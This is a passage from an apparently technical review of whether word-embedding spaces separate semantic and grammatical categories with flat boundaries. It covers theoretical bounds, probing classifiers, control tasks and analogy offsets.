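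With the sum as the direction, the method starts to fail for meaningless categories of about nine words, when the weakest member and the best outsider both score about 220. Better directions can separate larger categories. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, studied the convex hulls of n random Gaussian points in d dimensions. If d stays fixed while n grows, almost all the points end up inside the hull, as one would expect from two or three dimensions. If d is also large, every point is a corner, the line between any two points is an edge, and larger sets form faces of the hull. When a set forms a face, some hyperplane touches the hull at those points and has all the other points strictly on one side, so moving the hyperplane slightly inwards separates the set.

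They found two limits on the size of these sets. Almost every set of up to about d/(2 ln(n/d)) points forms a face, and every set of up to about d/(2e ln(n/d)) points does, where e ≈ 2.718. For 50,000 points in 300 dimensions, these formulas give about 29 and 11. These figures are rough because both formulas are approximations for large d. Forming a face is also a slightly stricter condition than being separable, since all the members must get exactly the same score.

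Among the 13 closed categories in the 2019 test, the seven rainbow colours and the twelve months are small enough that a random set of the same size would almost always be separable. An exact boundary around the colours would therefore not be evidence that the embedding groups them by meaning. The 50 US states and the 116 countries are well above the limit, so an exact boundary around all the countries would be evidence of such grouping.

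Real word vectors usually vary far more in some directions than in others, but Donoho and Tanner's result for random vectors allows for this, because rescaling the axes does not affect separability. Clustering does matter, because a boundary around the months has to exclude abbreviations, seasons and weekdays, which are much nearer to the months than random points would be. Real categories can therefore be harder to separate than random sets of the same size. A fair control would use sets of similar words that don't form a category, such as twelve words chosen at random from those nearest to *June*.

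### A space in which every attribute is separable

The 2019 conjecture of a fully separable space can be made precise using a table with a row for each attribute, a column for each word, and a plus or minus in each cell to show whether the word has the attribute. The table's sign rank is the lowest rank of any matrix of numbers with the same pattern of signs. It is within one of the smallest number of dimensions in which every attribute has a separating half-space.

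The conjecture is trivially true when there are at least as many dimensions as attributes. Each attribute can then have its own coordinate, set to 1 for the words that have it and 0 for the rest, which makes every attribute separable with a margin of one half. The interesting case is when there are more attributes than dimensions.

If no attribute has more than k words, 2k dimensions are enough, however many words and attributes there are. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, trace this bound to a 1985 paper by Alon, Frankl and Rödl. The construction that Grivas, Vergari and Lopez use in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* makes it easy to see. Place the words around a circle, with word j at angle t(j), and let its coordinates be the cosines and sines of t(j), 2t(j) and so on up to k·t(j). For a category with words at angles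 a, b, c and so on, score a word at angle t by

−(1 − cos(t − a)) × (1 − cos(t − b)) × (1 − cos(t − c)) × …

Each factor is zero at one member's angle and positive everywhere else, so members score 0 and all other words score below 0. Multiplying out the k factors gives a constant plus a weighted sum of those 2k coordinates, so the score is linear and the boundary is flat.

With k = 116, which covers the countries, 232 dimensions are enough to separate all 13 closed categories at once, as well as every other set of up to 116 words. In a 300-dimensional space, that leaves 68 coordinates, which can hold 68 large attributes such as plural and past tense. The space that Hanselowski and Gurevych hoped for is therefore mathematically possible at an ordinary size. It would be useless, because every category would still be separable if the words were placed around the circle in random order.

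The other drawback is the small margin. With 50,000 words spaced evenly around the circle and k = 1, a word's score exceeds its neighbours' by 8 × 10⁻⁹. Standard 32-bit numbers carry about seven significant digits, too few to distinguish these scores reliably. With k = 2 and one member on each side of a non-member, the non-member's score falls below the threshold by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Grivas and colleagues used this construction in classifiers that assign several labels to one input, such as diagnosis codes to a clinical note. The mathematics is the same, with codes in place of words and notes in place of attributes. They found that a trained 50-dimensional layer for 8,921 codes could not produce a particular combination of seven codes that occurs in the test data, although the circle construction can produce every combination of up to 24 codes in 50 dimensions. Across three datasets, trained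 layers could produce all the test combinations once they had more than 200 dimensions. Their replacement layer used the circle construction to guarantee that combinations were reachable, but they had to add trainable dimensions because the regions for some combinations were too small to hit.

Weller and colleagues calculated what a fixed margin costs. They study search systems that represent documents and queries as vectors and return the documents with the highest dot products. A query is thus a direction, and the relevant documents are the members of a category. Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that, for every possible set of k documents, some query scores all k at least 2γ above the rest. Two queries for different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. All these balls fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing volumes gives

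C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

Weller and colleagues take γ = 0.1 as a typical value. For 50,000 words, the formula then requires at least 46 dimensions for all sets of 12 words, 300 for all sets of 100 and 341 for all sets of 116. Without a margin, sets of 116 need no more than 232 dimensions. The requirement with a margin also grows with the number of words, whereas sign rank, for sets of a given size, stays bounded however many documents there are. For this reason, they moved the sign-rank argument, which an earlier version of the paper relied on, to an appendix.

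Even this bound is optimistic. In a further experiment, they used no text and let an optimiser adjust the vectors directly until every pair of documents was the top two results for some query. For 100 documents, the volume bound requires 4 dimensions, but the optimiser needed more than 18. A curve fitted to the results puts the limit for 300 dimensions near 106,000 documents, although this extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested.

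Trained models do much worse than freely optimised vectors. Weller and colleagues wrote 46 short documents about what people like and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. Four dimensions are enough in principle, and freely optimised vectors succeeded with 12. The best embedding models, with up to 4,096 dimensions, put fewer than 60% of the correct documents in the top two. Because these models have more than enough dimensions, the failure must come from how they learn to place text in the space.

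These bounds also cover every possible set of k words, which is far more than language needs, because almost none of those sets corresponds to an attribute that anyone would name. None of these results rules out a 300-dimensional space in which all the ordinary attributes of English are separable with a wide margin.

### Many attributes in one vector

Linear separation is limited by the number of attributes each word has, as well as by the number of words that share an attribute. *Queens* is plural, female, royal and a noun. If its vector is a sum of one vector for each attribute, as Hanselowski and Gurevych assume, then the other attributes interfere with reading any one of them.

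Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, analyse this situation for the internal vectors of language models. There are m attributes in total, each item has at most r of them, and its vector is the sum of their vectors. They ask how many dimensions are needed to recover every attribute of every possible item to within a fixed error. For linear readouts, a number proportional to r² log m is enough, and nearly that many are necessary. If any decoding method is allowed, a number proportional to r log(m/r) is enough. Increasing the total number of attributes therefore requires few extra dimensions, but doubling the number per word roughly quadruples the dimensions that linear readouts need. The lower bound for linear readouts also holds for yes-or-no attributes that only have to fall on the correct side of a threshold.

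Between these two requirements, the vectors determine every attribute exactly, but linear readouts cannot recover them all. Hanselowski and Gurevych suspected this situation, which can arise even though each vector is a plain sum.

Garg and colleagues also show that the best direction for reading an attribute can differ from the direction that represents it. For example, if plural adds (1, 0) to a word's vector and animal adds (1, 1), then scoring words along (1, 0) gives a singular animal word the same score as a plural word for an object. Scoring along (1, −1) fixes this because plural adds 1 to the score and animal adds 0, but the root method does not make this correction.

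A rough calculation shows how interference between attributes could cause errors at the scale of a real embedding. If each attribute has a random direction of length 1 in 300 dimensions and every word is the sum of ten attributes, then a word that is not a month scores 0 on average along the *month* direction, with a standard deviation of √(10/300) ≈ 0.18. A month scores about 1, with nearly the same spread. A threshold of 0.5 wrongly includes 0.3% of the other words, or about 150 in a vocabulary of 50,000, for a category of twelve. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves about one wrong member, but each month then has a 7% chance of scoring too low, so on average nearly one of the twelve is missed. These errors occur along the attribute's own direction even though the space has no irregular regions. Some other direction would probably separate the months exactly, because there are only twelve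 of them.

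## Classifiers trained on labelled words

A 300-dimensional space can in principle have a flat boundary for every ordinary attribute, but embeddings learned from text may not. Researchers test this by training probes with flat boundaries, and often fit a curved boundary to the same words for comparison. If the space encodes an attribute but no flat boundary can separate it, as Hanselowski and Gurevych suspected, the curved boundary should do clearly better.

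### Flat and curved boundaries around nouns

Sasano and Korhonen made the most detailed comparison. For each of 1,000 English verbs, they took 250 nouns that often occur as its object, used 200 as known members of the verb's class and held back the other 50. For *play*, the known members might include *role*, *game* and *golf*, and *basketball* might be held back. Each method then ranked one held-back noun among 999 nouns from other classes. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which counts first place as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3 and so on. A random order would average about 0.0075.

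They repeated the test with 109 classes from WordNet, a hand-built database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. One class is placental mammals, such as *dog*, *llama* and *hedgehog*. The scores below are averages over three 300-dimensional embeddings: skip-gram, GloVe and CBOW (word2vec's other method, which predicts a word from its neighbours).

| Method | Trained on non-members? | Verb objects | WordNet classes |
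|---|---|---|---|
| Angle to the members' mean | no | 0.182 | 0.167 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the members | no | 0.253 | 0.156 |
| Mixture of several normal distributions | no | 0.238 | 0.153 |
| Similarity to the nearest members | no | 0.209 | 0.161 |
| One-class SVM | no | 0.209 | 0.164 |
| Angle to the difference between the two means | yes | 0.204 | 0.186 |
| SVM with a flat boundary | yes | 0.344 | 0.231 |
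| SVM with a curved boundary | yes | 0.377 | 0.243 |

The curved SVM scores a word v by its closeness to individual training words x(i):

Σ a(i) · exp(−γ‖v − x(i)‖²) + b,

where a(i) is positive for members and negative for non-members, and γ controls how quickly a training word's influence fades with distance. The boundary can therefore wrap around several separate clusters of members. This freedom raised the score by only about 10% for verb objects and 5% for WordNet classes. The step from the members' mean to a well-chosen flat boundary was far larger, at 89% and 39%.

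A mixture of normal distributions scored slightly lower than a single one on both sets, which suggests that most classes do not consist of separate clusters. A single normal distribution helped with verb objects, probably because it allows a class to spread further in some directions than in others.

Sasano and Korhonen also varied the number of dimensions, using Japanese verbs and their objects.

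| Dimensions | Members' mean | Flat SVM | Curved SVM | Lead of curved over flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.169 | 0.284 | 0.357 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.174 | 0.337 | 0.404 | 20% |
| 200 | 0.172 | 0.381 | 0.434 | 14% |
| 300 | 0.168 | 0.394 | 0.436 | 11% |

Extra dimensions helped the flat boundary more than the curved one. This fits the mathematics, since each dimension gives a flat boundary one more number to adjust, while the curved boundary was already flexible. A flat boundary misses a good deal of the information about these classes at 50 dimensions, but at 300 it can capture most of what the curved SVM finds.

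Having few examples could explain much of the shortfall in the 0.39 score. On the same Japanese classes, the flat SVM scored 0.233 with 25 known members, 0.348 with 100 and 0.39 with 200. The score was still rising at 200, so there was probably a better flat boundary than the one the SVM found.

### Semantic classes in Wikipedia

Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, were more negative about flat boundaries. They used the links in Wikipedia to label words with 34 classes, such as person, location, food and organisation. The word *apple* belongs to both food and organisation, because some of its links go to the article on the fruit and others to the article on the company. For each class, they trained a logistic regression, which has a flat boundary, and a small neural network, which has a curved one. They trained on 44,250 words and tested on another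 44,250. The scores are F1, pooled over all words and classes, for 300-dimensional vectors.

| Vectors | Training words | Flat | Curved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 44,250 | 0.745 | 0.787 |
| Skip-gram with word order | 44,250 | 0.760 | 0.797 |
| Skip-gram with word order | 13,000 | 0.711 | 0.715 |
| Public GloVe | 13,000 | 0.667 | 0.685 |
| Public fastText | 13,000 | 0.699 | 0.697 |

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that the space is not linearly separable with respect to these classes, because the neural network performed best. The smaller test weakens that conclusion. It used only single words that also occur in the public GloVe and fastText vocabularies, and the network's lead nearly vanished, even for vectors of the same type that had shown a clear lead before. Training on fewer words would not remove a curved arrangement of the classes. More likely, the network needs many examples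 before its flexibility improves its results, or its advantage lies mainly with words that the smaller test left out.

The scores also measure performance on held-out words, so they cannot rule out a flat boundary that fits every known word. Exact separation is unlikely anyway, because some of the labels are wrong. The labels come from an automatic match between Wikipedia pages and a knowledge base, and the researchers merged 113 fine-grained types into 34 broad ones to reduce the noise.

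### Senses that a single vector loses

The clearest pattern in the Wikipedia errors is that the classifier had trouble detecting the rare senses of words with several meanings. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured what share of a word's uses belonged to each of its classes. The classifier's chance of detecting a class dropped sharply when that class accounted for less than 30% of the uses. They used the neural network for this analysis, so the drop occurred even with a curved boundary.

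A linear classifier can miss a food word that usually means something else. Suppose that food words score about 1 along some direction and company names about 0, and that a word's vector is the average of its senses, weighted by how often each occurs. If 20% of the uses of *apple* refer to the fruit and the rest to the company, *apple* scores about 0.2, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 misses it. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would include *apple*, but also any company name that scores above 0.15.

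To test the effect of the weights, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues replaced each linked word in the text with a separate token for each sense, such as *apple-food* and *apple-organisation*, and trained a vector for each. They then summed these sense vectors to build new word vectors. When the senses were weighted by frequency, a linear classifier scored 0.699 on the new vectors, compared with 0.745 on ordinary skip-gram vectors. With equal weights, it scored 0.800. A neural network scored 0.787 on the ordinary vectors, so weighting the senses equally helped more than using a nonlinear classifier.

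A single vector can therefore represent several senses, but the rare ones are hard to find because training gives them little weight. Giving every sense equal weight can also cause errors. *Friday* is occasionally part of a location's name, as in Friday Mountain, and a system using equal-weight vectors mistakenly labelled the word as a location in a sentence about an announcement made on a Friday.

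Sasano and Korhonen had the same problem with WordNet. Words that belonged to a class only through an infrequent sense ranked low as members of it, such as *stock* in the class that covers livestock. An error analysis would count these words as missed members, although their vectors reflect quite accurately how people use them.

Researchers can rarely vary the balance of a word's senses in real text without changing anything else. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze (2016), in *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations*, therefore wrote small artificial grammars and generated 100,000 sentences from each. In one of these languages, 50 words occurred only in one type of context, 45 only in a second type, and five ambiguous words in both. They trained a linear SVM on the 95 unambiguous words and tested whether it could detect that the ambiguous words could occur in the second type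 of context.

When the two senses were equally common, the SVM was close to 100% accurate with all six types of vectors. With vectors made from co-occurrence counts, it found none of the ambiguous words once the sense in question fell to about 35% of uses. With skip-gram, it stayed close to 100% accurate even when the other sense was three times as common. The classifier for the Wikipedia words already performed poorly at that imbalance, but the artificial words had only two senses and very regular contexts, which probably made the task much easier.

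Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze also built a language in which nouns and adjectives had a masculine or feminine gender. Gender was one of several things that determined a word's neighbours. An SVM trained on the nouns classified every adjective correctly, for all six types of vectors and in all ten trials. For the two types they examined further, a word's nearest neighbour had the wrong gender 25% and 29% of the time. A flat boundary learned from one part of speech can therefore identify an attribute in another, even when the attribute makes up a small part of each vector and overall similarity is unreliable.

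In another of their tests, some words occurred only between *a* and *b*, in either order, while others could also occur between two *a*'s or two *b*'s. Both kinds had *a* on the left half the time and *b* the other half, and the same was true on the right. Vectors that count left and right neighbours separately are therefore the same for both kinds, apart from chance variation, so no boundary could separate them. The SVM put all four test words in one class with these vectors, and also with CBOW, but classified all four correctly with skip-gram. A probe can therefore fail because the vectors don't record the attribute at all, and not only because they record it in a form that a flat boundary can't separate.

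### Number, tense and other grammatical attributes

Grammatical attributes are easier to read from word vectors than most semantic classes. *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis* (Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues, 2018) used logistic regression to tell singular from plural English nouns. The classifier was 84.3% accurate with 64-dimensional CBOW vectors trained on 900,000 words of text, and 95.9% accurate with vectors trained on 110 million words. The larger corpus removed more than two thirds of the errors while the boundary stayed linear and the vectors kept 64 dimensions, so most of the errors must have come from poorly trained vectors.

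Polish is a harder test because its nouns, verbs and adjectives have so many forms. Orzechowska and Baayen (2026), in *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics*, used linear discriminant analysis, which also draws flat boundaries. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂, its direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂),

where Σ describes how widely words vary within a class in each direction. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ plays down directions in which words vary a lot for other reasons.

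They held back one word form at a time and predicted its attributes from the rest, using two embeddings, word2vec and fastText. FastText builds a word's vector partly from vectors for its letter sequences, so it can use word endings. Word2vec treats every form as an indivisible unit, so it is the better test of whether context alone reveals grammar. The baselines in brackets are the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

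| Attribute | Word2vec | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Number (singular or plural) | 90% (68%) | 96% (65%) |
| Tense (past, present or future) | 90% (65%) | 99% (49%) |
| Person | 93% (84%) | 99% (60%) |
| Aspect (completed or ongoing) | 85% (59%) | 97% (60%) |
| Case | 83% (29%) | 89% (28%) |
| Gender (three classes) | 77% (39%) | 87% (38%) |

The rows have different baselines, so their accuracies are not directly comparable. Person has the highest word2vec accuracy, but guessing alone gets 84%, so using the vectors removes a little over half of the errors made by guessing. For case, it removes about three quarters, although the accuracy is ten points lower.

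With fastText, the classifier misclassified 134 of 4,826 singular forms as plural and 157 of 2,566 plural forms as singular. Orzechowska and Baayen attribute such errors to forms that serve as both. *Schroniska*, for instance, means either "of the shelter" or "shelters". Its single vector mixes both uses, but the researchers labelled each form only by its most frequent use. The same ambiguity affects case. The classifier identified only 64% of accusative forms and classified most of the others as nominative. For many Polish words the two forms are identical, so the classifier's placement of such a word may reflect its uses better than the label does.

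Some studies avoid this problem by leaving out ambiguous words. In *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA*, Musil (2019) used a small neural network to predict the part of speech of Czech words from their word2vec vectors. Musil first discarded all forms with more than one possible part of speech, which left 21,882 forms. The network's accuracy was 95.0%, but it would probably be lower on the full vocabulary.

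High overall accuracy can also hide failures on small classes. In *An Exploratory Analysis on the Explanatory Potential of Embedding-Based Measures*, Mohamed and Baayen (2025) used linear discriminant analysis to predict which of ten prefixes each of 4,226 Malay words had. The predictions were right 93% of the time, against a baseline of 40%. The classifier recognised 98% of the 1,680 words with the most common prefix, *meN-*, but only 14 of the 35 words with *pe-* and none of the three with *peri-*. The vectors came from fastText, so even the good results may partly reflect spelling.

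### Dangerous things, yellow things and things with wheels

Dangerous things are a less uniform group than months or plurals, since they include both weapons and animals, and many of their closest neighbours are harmless. In *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) tested whether word2vec vectors capture properties of this kind.

Sommerauer and Fokkens began with a dataset in which 30 people listed the properties of each of 638 concepts. The dataset gave good positive examples but unreliable negative ones, because people leave out obvious properties. For *falcon*, participants listed that it is a bird but not that it is an animal. Sommerauer and Fokkens could infer some true negatives from other properties. Food, for example, does not have wheels. But if all the negatives for "has wheels" are foods, animals and plants, a classifier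 can succeed by recognising vehicles without detecting wheels.

They therefore added words close to the positive examples, searching around *car*, *sledge* and *ship*, among others, and asked crowd workers whether each had the property. This is a much stricter test than using random non-members.

Sommerauer and Fokkens compared logistic regression and a small neural network with a method that accepts the words nearest to the mean vector of words known to have a property. If the classifiers succeed where the mean fails, they are probably detecting the property itself in the vectors rather than just relying on overall similarity. The results suggested that the vectors capture properties that affect how things interact with the world, such as being dangerous, but not perceptual ones such as colour. Sommerauer and Fokkens had predicted this, reasoning that danger affects what people write about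 a thing, whereas its colour usually makes little difference. They call the findings preliminary because the datasets were small.

The neural network did better than logistic regression in many cases. Logistic regression adds up weighted contributions from all 300 dimensions, although the paper suggests that it can react only to individual ones. But logistic regression can't let the effect of one dimension depend on the value of another. Identifying dangerous things could conceivably require such dependence, if the features that distinguish a tiger from a zebra had nothing to do with those that distinguish a firearm from a kitchen knife. However, one direction can also combine several such differences, so the network's advantage alone does not show that a flat boundary can't separate the words for dangerous things from the rest.

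Crowd workers could answer "yes", "mostly", "possibly" or "no". Sommerauer and Fokkens also left out the "possibly" cases and those still in dispute. These hardest cases are the words one would expect to find near a boundary, if there is one.

### What a high score does not establish

A probe might succeed by memorising the words without learning anything general about the attribute. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same in all contexts, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. They defined selectivity as probe accuracy on the real tags minus probe accuracy on the random ones.

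The vectors came from ELMo, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was only 0.1 points better on the real tags but much better at memorising. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the random score to 80.6% and the real one only to 97.2%. By this measure, a small advantage for a probe that can learn curved boundaries is poor evidence that an attribute has one.

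Control tasks remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags look nothing like language. *Love* can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same tag everywhere, so the best solution is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unknown words.

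In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. It therefore seemed to be the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. Because of this conflict, the paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, a doubt supported by Cover's count of separable labellings.

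In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the same word can occur in both the training and the test sentences, and they note that this overlap sets the ceiling for accuracy on random tags. With static embeddings, however, a probe tested on held-out words was not trained on their vectors, so it can't predict random labels for them better than chance. Good accuracy on held-out words therefore can't come from memorising individual words.

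It does not rule out help from related words. In what amounts to an accidental control task, Orzechowska and Baayen also used word2vec vectors to predict how many consonants a Polish word begins with, and reached 71% accuracy against a baseline of 55%. Since word2vec has no access to spelling, they see this as evidence of a link between a word's form and its meaning.

But the 5,936 forms in that test come from only 412 dictionary words, an average of 14 each. When the researchers held back one form of *wprowadzać* ("to introduce"), its other forms, which begin with the same consonants, stayed in the training data and probably had similar vectors. A classifier could do well by recognising the verb and repeating its label. By Cover's count, a flat boundary in 300 dimensions is flexible enough to do this for 412 well-separated words.

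This problem affects the results for number and tense less. The same noun has both singular and plural forms, so recognising the noun does not reveal its number. The result for aspect is more doubtful, because Polish usually has separate verbs for completed and ongoing actions. Testing the classifier on dictionary words with all their forms held back from training would show how much related forms contribute to the results.

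Orzechowska and Baayen also examined how many dimensions a classifier needs. They rotated the space so that the first dimension covered the most variation between words, the second the next most, and so on. A classifier could predict tense almost perfectly from the first ten dimensions, but it needed at least 200 to predict the number of initial consonants. Tense evidently shapes the space on a large scale. Predicting the number of consonants depends on many small differences, as one would expect if the classifier were telling individual verbs apart.

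A classifier's accuracy does not show whether an attribute lies along the main directions of variation in the vectors. Musil found that part of speech could be predicted with 95.0% accuracy from word2vec vectors and 94.7% from the input vectors of a translation system. In the translation system's vectors, the direction of greatest variation separated verbs from nouns, whereas in word2vec the distinction appeared only in the directions ranked third to fifth by variation.

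### Whether the categories have flat boundaries at all

Every test so far has treated a word as either a member of a category or a non-member, but people treat membership of many categories as a matter of degree. In 1975 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked 209 students to rate how well items fitted their idea of a category, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. For furniture, *chair* and *sofa* tied for the best average rating, 1.04, while *stove* ranked fiftieth out of 60 with 5.4. A classifier that leaves *stove* out of furniture is arguably making a mistake that a person might also make, or no mistake at all.

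Sasano and Korhonen checked whether their methods reproduced Rosch's typicality rankings for eight categories. The best method used a word's angle to the difference between the members' mean and the non-members' mean. Its average rank correlation was 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. The flat SVM reached 0.33, the curved SVM 0.28 and the members' mean 0.20. The curved SVM was the best at finding members but ranked their typicality less accurately than the flat one. All these correlations are weak, but they suggest that a single direction carries some information about degrees of membership, which a yes-or-no boundary discards.

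Some categories may not have flat boundaries in people's minds either. Ruts, Storms and Hampton (2004) tested this with human similarity data and reportedly found that categories of artefacts (things people make) violated linear separability. If so, an embedding that matched human similarity perfectly would reproduce those violations, so they would not be defects. But the result might not carry over to 300 dimensions, because researchers usually represent human similarity data in only a few dimensions, where a non-member can much more easily fall between a category's members.

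## Vector differences between singular and plural, present and past

A probe classifies one word at a time. Researchers have also compared pairs of words to see whether the offset, or vector difference, between *dog* and *dogs* is the same as the one between *table* and *tables*. If all these offsets were equal, any one of them would give a direction for plural number, and researchers wouldn't need to train a classifier to find it.

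### The analogy test

The *king* and *queen* arithmetic of Mikolov and colleagues has become a standard test. To answer "*dog* is to *dogs* as *table* is to what?", a program returns the word x with the highest value of

cos(x, dogs − dog + table),

which is the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the computed point. The program may not return any of the three words in the question.

GloVe's score of 75% comes from Google's test set, in which more than half of the 8,869 questions about meaning concern countries and their capitals. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a more balanced set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. For grammar and word formation, they avoided words such as *walks*, which can be a noun or a verb. They then trained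 one set of GloVe vectors, which scored 80.4% on Google's questions and 28.5% on BATS, so the gap can't come from differences in training.

Drozd and colleagues broke down the BATS scores of a similar GloVe model by type of relation. They also tried averaging the offsets of many pairs, and their own method, which combines a classifier with similarity to the starting word.

| Type of relation | Example | Offset of one pair | Average offset | Classifier and similarity |
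|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student, students | 59.9% | 68.8% | 74.6% |
| Word formation | able, unable | 10.2% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| World knowledge | Athens, Greece | 31.5% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Word meaning | sofa, couch | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

Averaging the differences over many pairs helps because the two words in any one pair also differ in ways unrelated to the attribute. *Queen*, for instance, is also the name of a band, so queen − king contains more than gender.

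Vector differences work best for inflection, but their accuracy varies. Using vectors made from co-occurrence counts, Gladkova and colleagues got 71% accuracy for regular plurals and 50% for plurals with a spelling change, such as *wives*. Accuracy for the past tense was 32% starting from *follow*, 30% from *following* and 25% from *follows*. The step from *follow* to *following* scored 71%, so the difficulty is not with verbs in general. The past tense may score lower because *followed* is also a participle, as in "was followed", and its single vector mixes the two uses.

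The high score for plurals is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) ignored the offset and returned the nearest neighbour of the singular, which was the right plural 70% of the time. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the right plural 45% of the time. When Linzen stopped excluding the question's own words as answers, the program returned the starting word 93% of the time. For example, dogs − dog + table gave *table*.

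Linzen also found that the embedding with the best analogy score does not always have the most consistent offsets. Of three skip-gram spaces, the one trained with the narrowest window of neighbouring words had the lowest overall accuracy (53%) but beat the nearest-neighbour baseline by the most (42 points). The most accurate space (60%) beat the baseline by 36 points.

### How parallel the offsets are

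A short calculation explains why the program so often returns the starting word. Let b be the vector for *table* and b* the vector for *tables*, both of length 1, with o(b) = b* − b as their offset. Let o(a) be the offset of the other pair. The program prefers *tables* to *table* if (b + o(a))·(b* − b) is positive. For vectors of length 1, b·(b* − b) equals −‖o(b)‖²/2, so the condition becomes

o(a)·o(b) > ‖o(b)‖²/2.

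If the two offsets are equally long, the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees (a cosine above 0.5).

*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) derived a condition of this kind and measured the offsets in Google's word2vec vectors. For inflection, the mean cosine between two offsets of the same relation was 0.295, an angle of about 73 degrees. The offsets are too far apart to pass the test without the ban, but much closer than chance.

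Some of this parallelism does not depend on pairing words correctly. If all singulars lie in one region and all plurals in another, then tables − dog and dogs − table also point roughly the same way. Fournier and colleagues therefore shuffled the second words within each relation and compared the shuffled offsets with the true ones. Their pairing consistency score is the chance that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so a score of 0.5 means correct pairing makes no difference.

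| Type of relation | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The vector differences for inflection share a real but loose common direction. GloVe gave a similar pairing consistency for inflection (0.860), as did the token embeddings of the language model BERT (0.821), but those of GPT-2 reached only 0.651.

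For world knowledge, the offsets stay mostly parallel when the pairs are shuffled. Such an embedding may separate capitals from countries very well while encoding little about which capital goes with which country. This is a serious problem for analogies but not for a flat boundary, which only has to separate the two groups. Shuffling also doesn't change the average offset, which is always the mean of the second words minus the mean of the first.

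### From offsets to a boundary

Even if every plural's vector is its singular's vector plus the same offset o, a hyperplane may not separate the singulars from the plurals. Separation requires a direction w along which the lowest-scoring plural is above the highest-scoring singular, where a word's score is the dot product of its vector with w. This means w·o must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest singular scores. For example, if *dog* and *chair* are at 0 and 3 on a line and the offset is 1, then *dogs* and *chairs* are at 1 and 4, and no threshold separates the singulars from the plurals.

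A second dimension can make the singulars and plurals linearly separable. If the singulars are at (0, 0) and (3, 0) and the offset is (1, 0.2), the plurals are at (1, 0.2) and (4, 0.2). Because the singulars have the same second coordinate, a horizontal line at height 0.1 separates the two sets, even though the offset is mostly parallel to that line. If the second singular moves to (3, 0.5), its plural moves to (4, 0.7), and no horizontal line separates the sets. A tilted line still does, because the weight vector w = (−0.5, 3) gives both singulars a score of 0 and both plurals a score of 0.1.

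Adding a third singular at (0, 1) rules this out too, because the plural at (1, 0.2) then lies inside the triangle of singulars. Only a further dimension could allow a linear boundary to separate the singulars from the plurals.

These examples use a direction along which the singulars don't differ. In 300 dimensions, such a direction always exists for up to 300 singulars, and a constant offset o will almost certainly have some component along it. With thousands of nouns, however, the singulars differ in every direction, so the general criterion applies, and the sets are separable unless o equals the difference between two weighted averages of singulars.

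Real offsets vary from noun to noun. For a flat boundary to separate singulars from plurals, each plural must score higher than its own singular along w, the boundary's normal vector pointing toward the plurals, so w·o must be positive for every noun's offset o. If two nouns had exactly opposite offsets, the midpoint of their plurals would coincide with the midpoint of their singulars, and no flat boundary could separate the sets. The offsets can differ by any amount in directions perpendicular to w. An embedding can therefore fail the analogy test badly and still have a flat boundary for number, provided that the nouns themselves don't vary too much along w.

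### Plurals of fruit and plurals of people

Plural offsets differ from noun to noun in a systematic way. Shafaei-Bajestan, Moradipour-Tari and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization*, took 14,699 nouns with regular plurals from American television news and looked up their vectors in Google's word2vec release. The offsets had a median length of 2.88, compared with about 3.3 for the nouns' own vectors. The average of all the offsets had a length of only 0.64, so most of each offset must cancel against the others. These lengths imply a mean cosine between offsets of roughly 0.05, far below the 0.295 for inflection in BATS. However, BATS also covers verbs and adjectives, and it uses the most frequent pairs available.

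When the researchers plotted the offsets in two dimensions, those for nouns in the same WordNet category tended to cluster, with people in one area and animals in another. They suggest that the clusters reflect how things occur together in the world. For example, cars line up in traffic or a car park, oranges lie in piles, and bananas grow and are sold in bunches. English uses the same plural ending for all of them, but *Making sense of spoken plurals* (2022) points out that semantic class and plurality interact in the grammar of Swahili and Kiowa.

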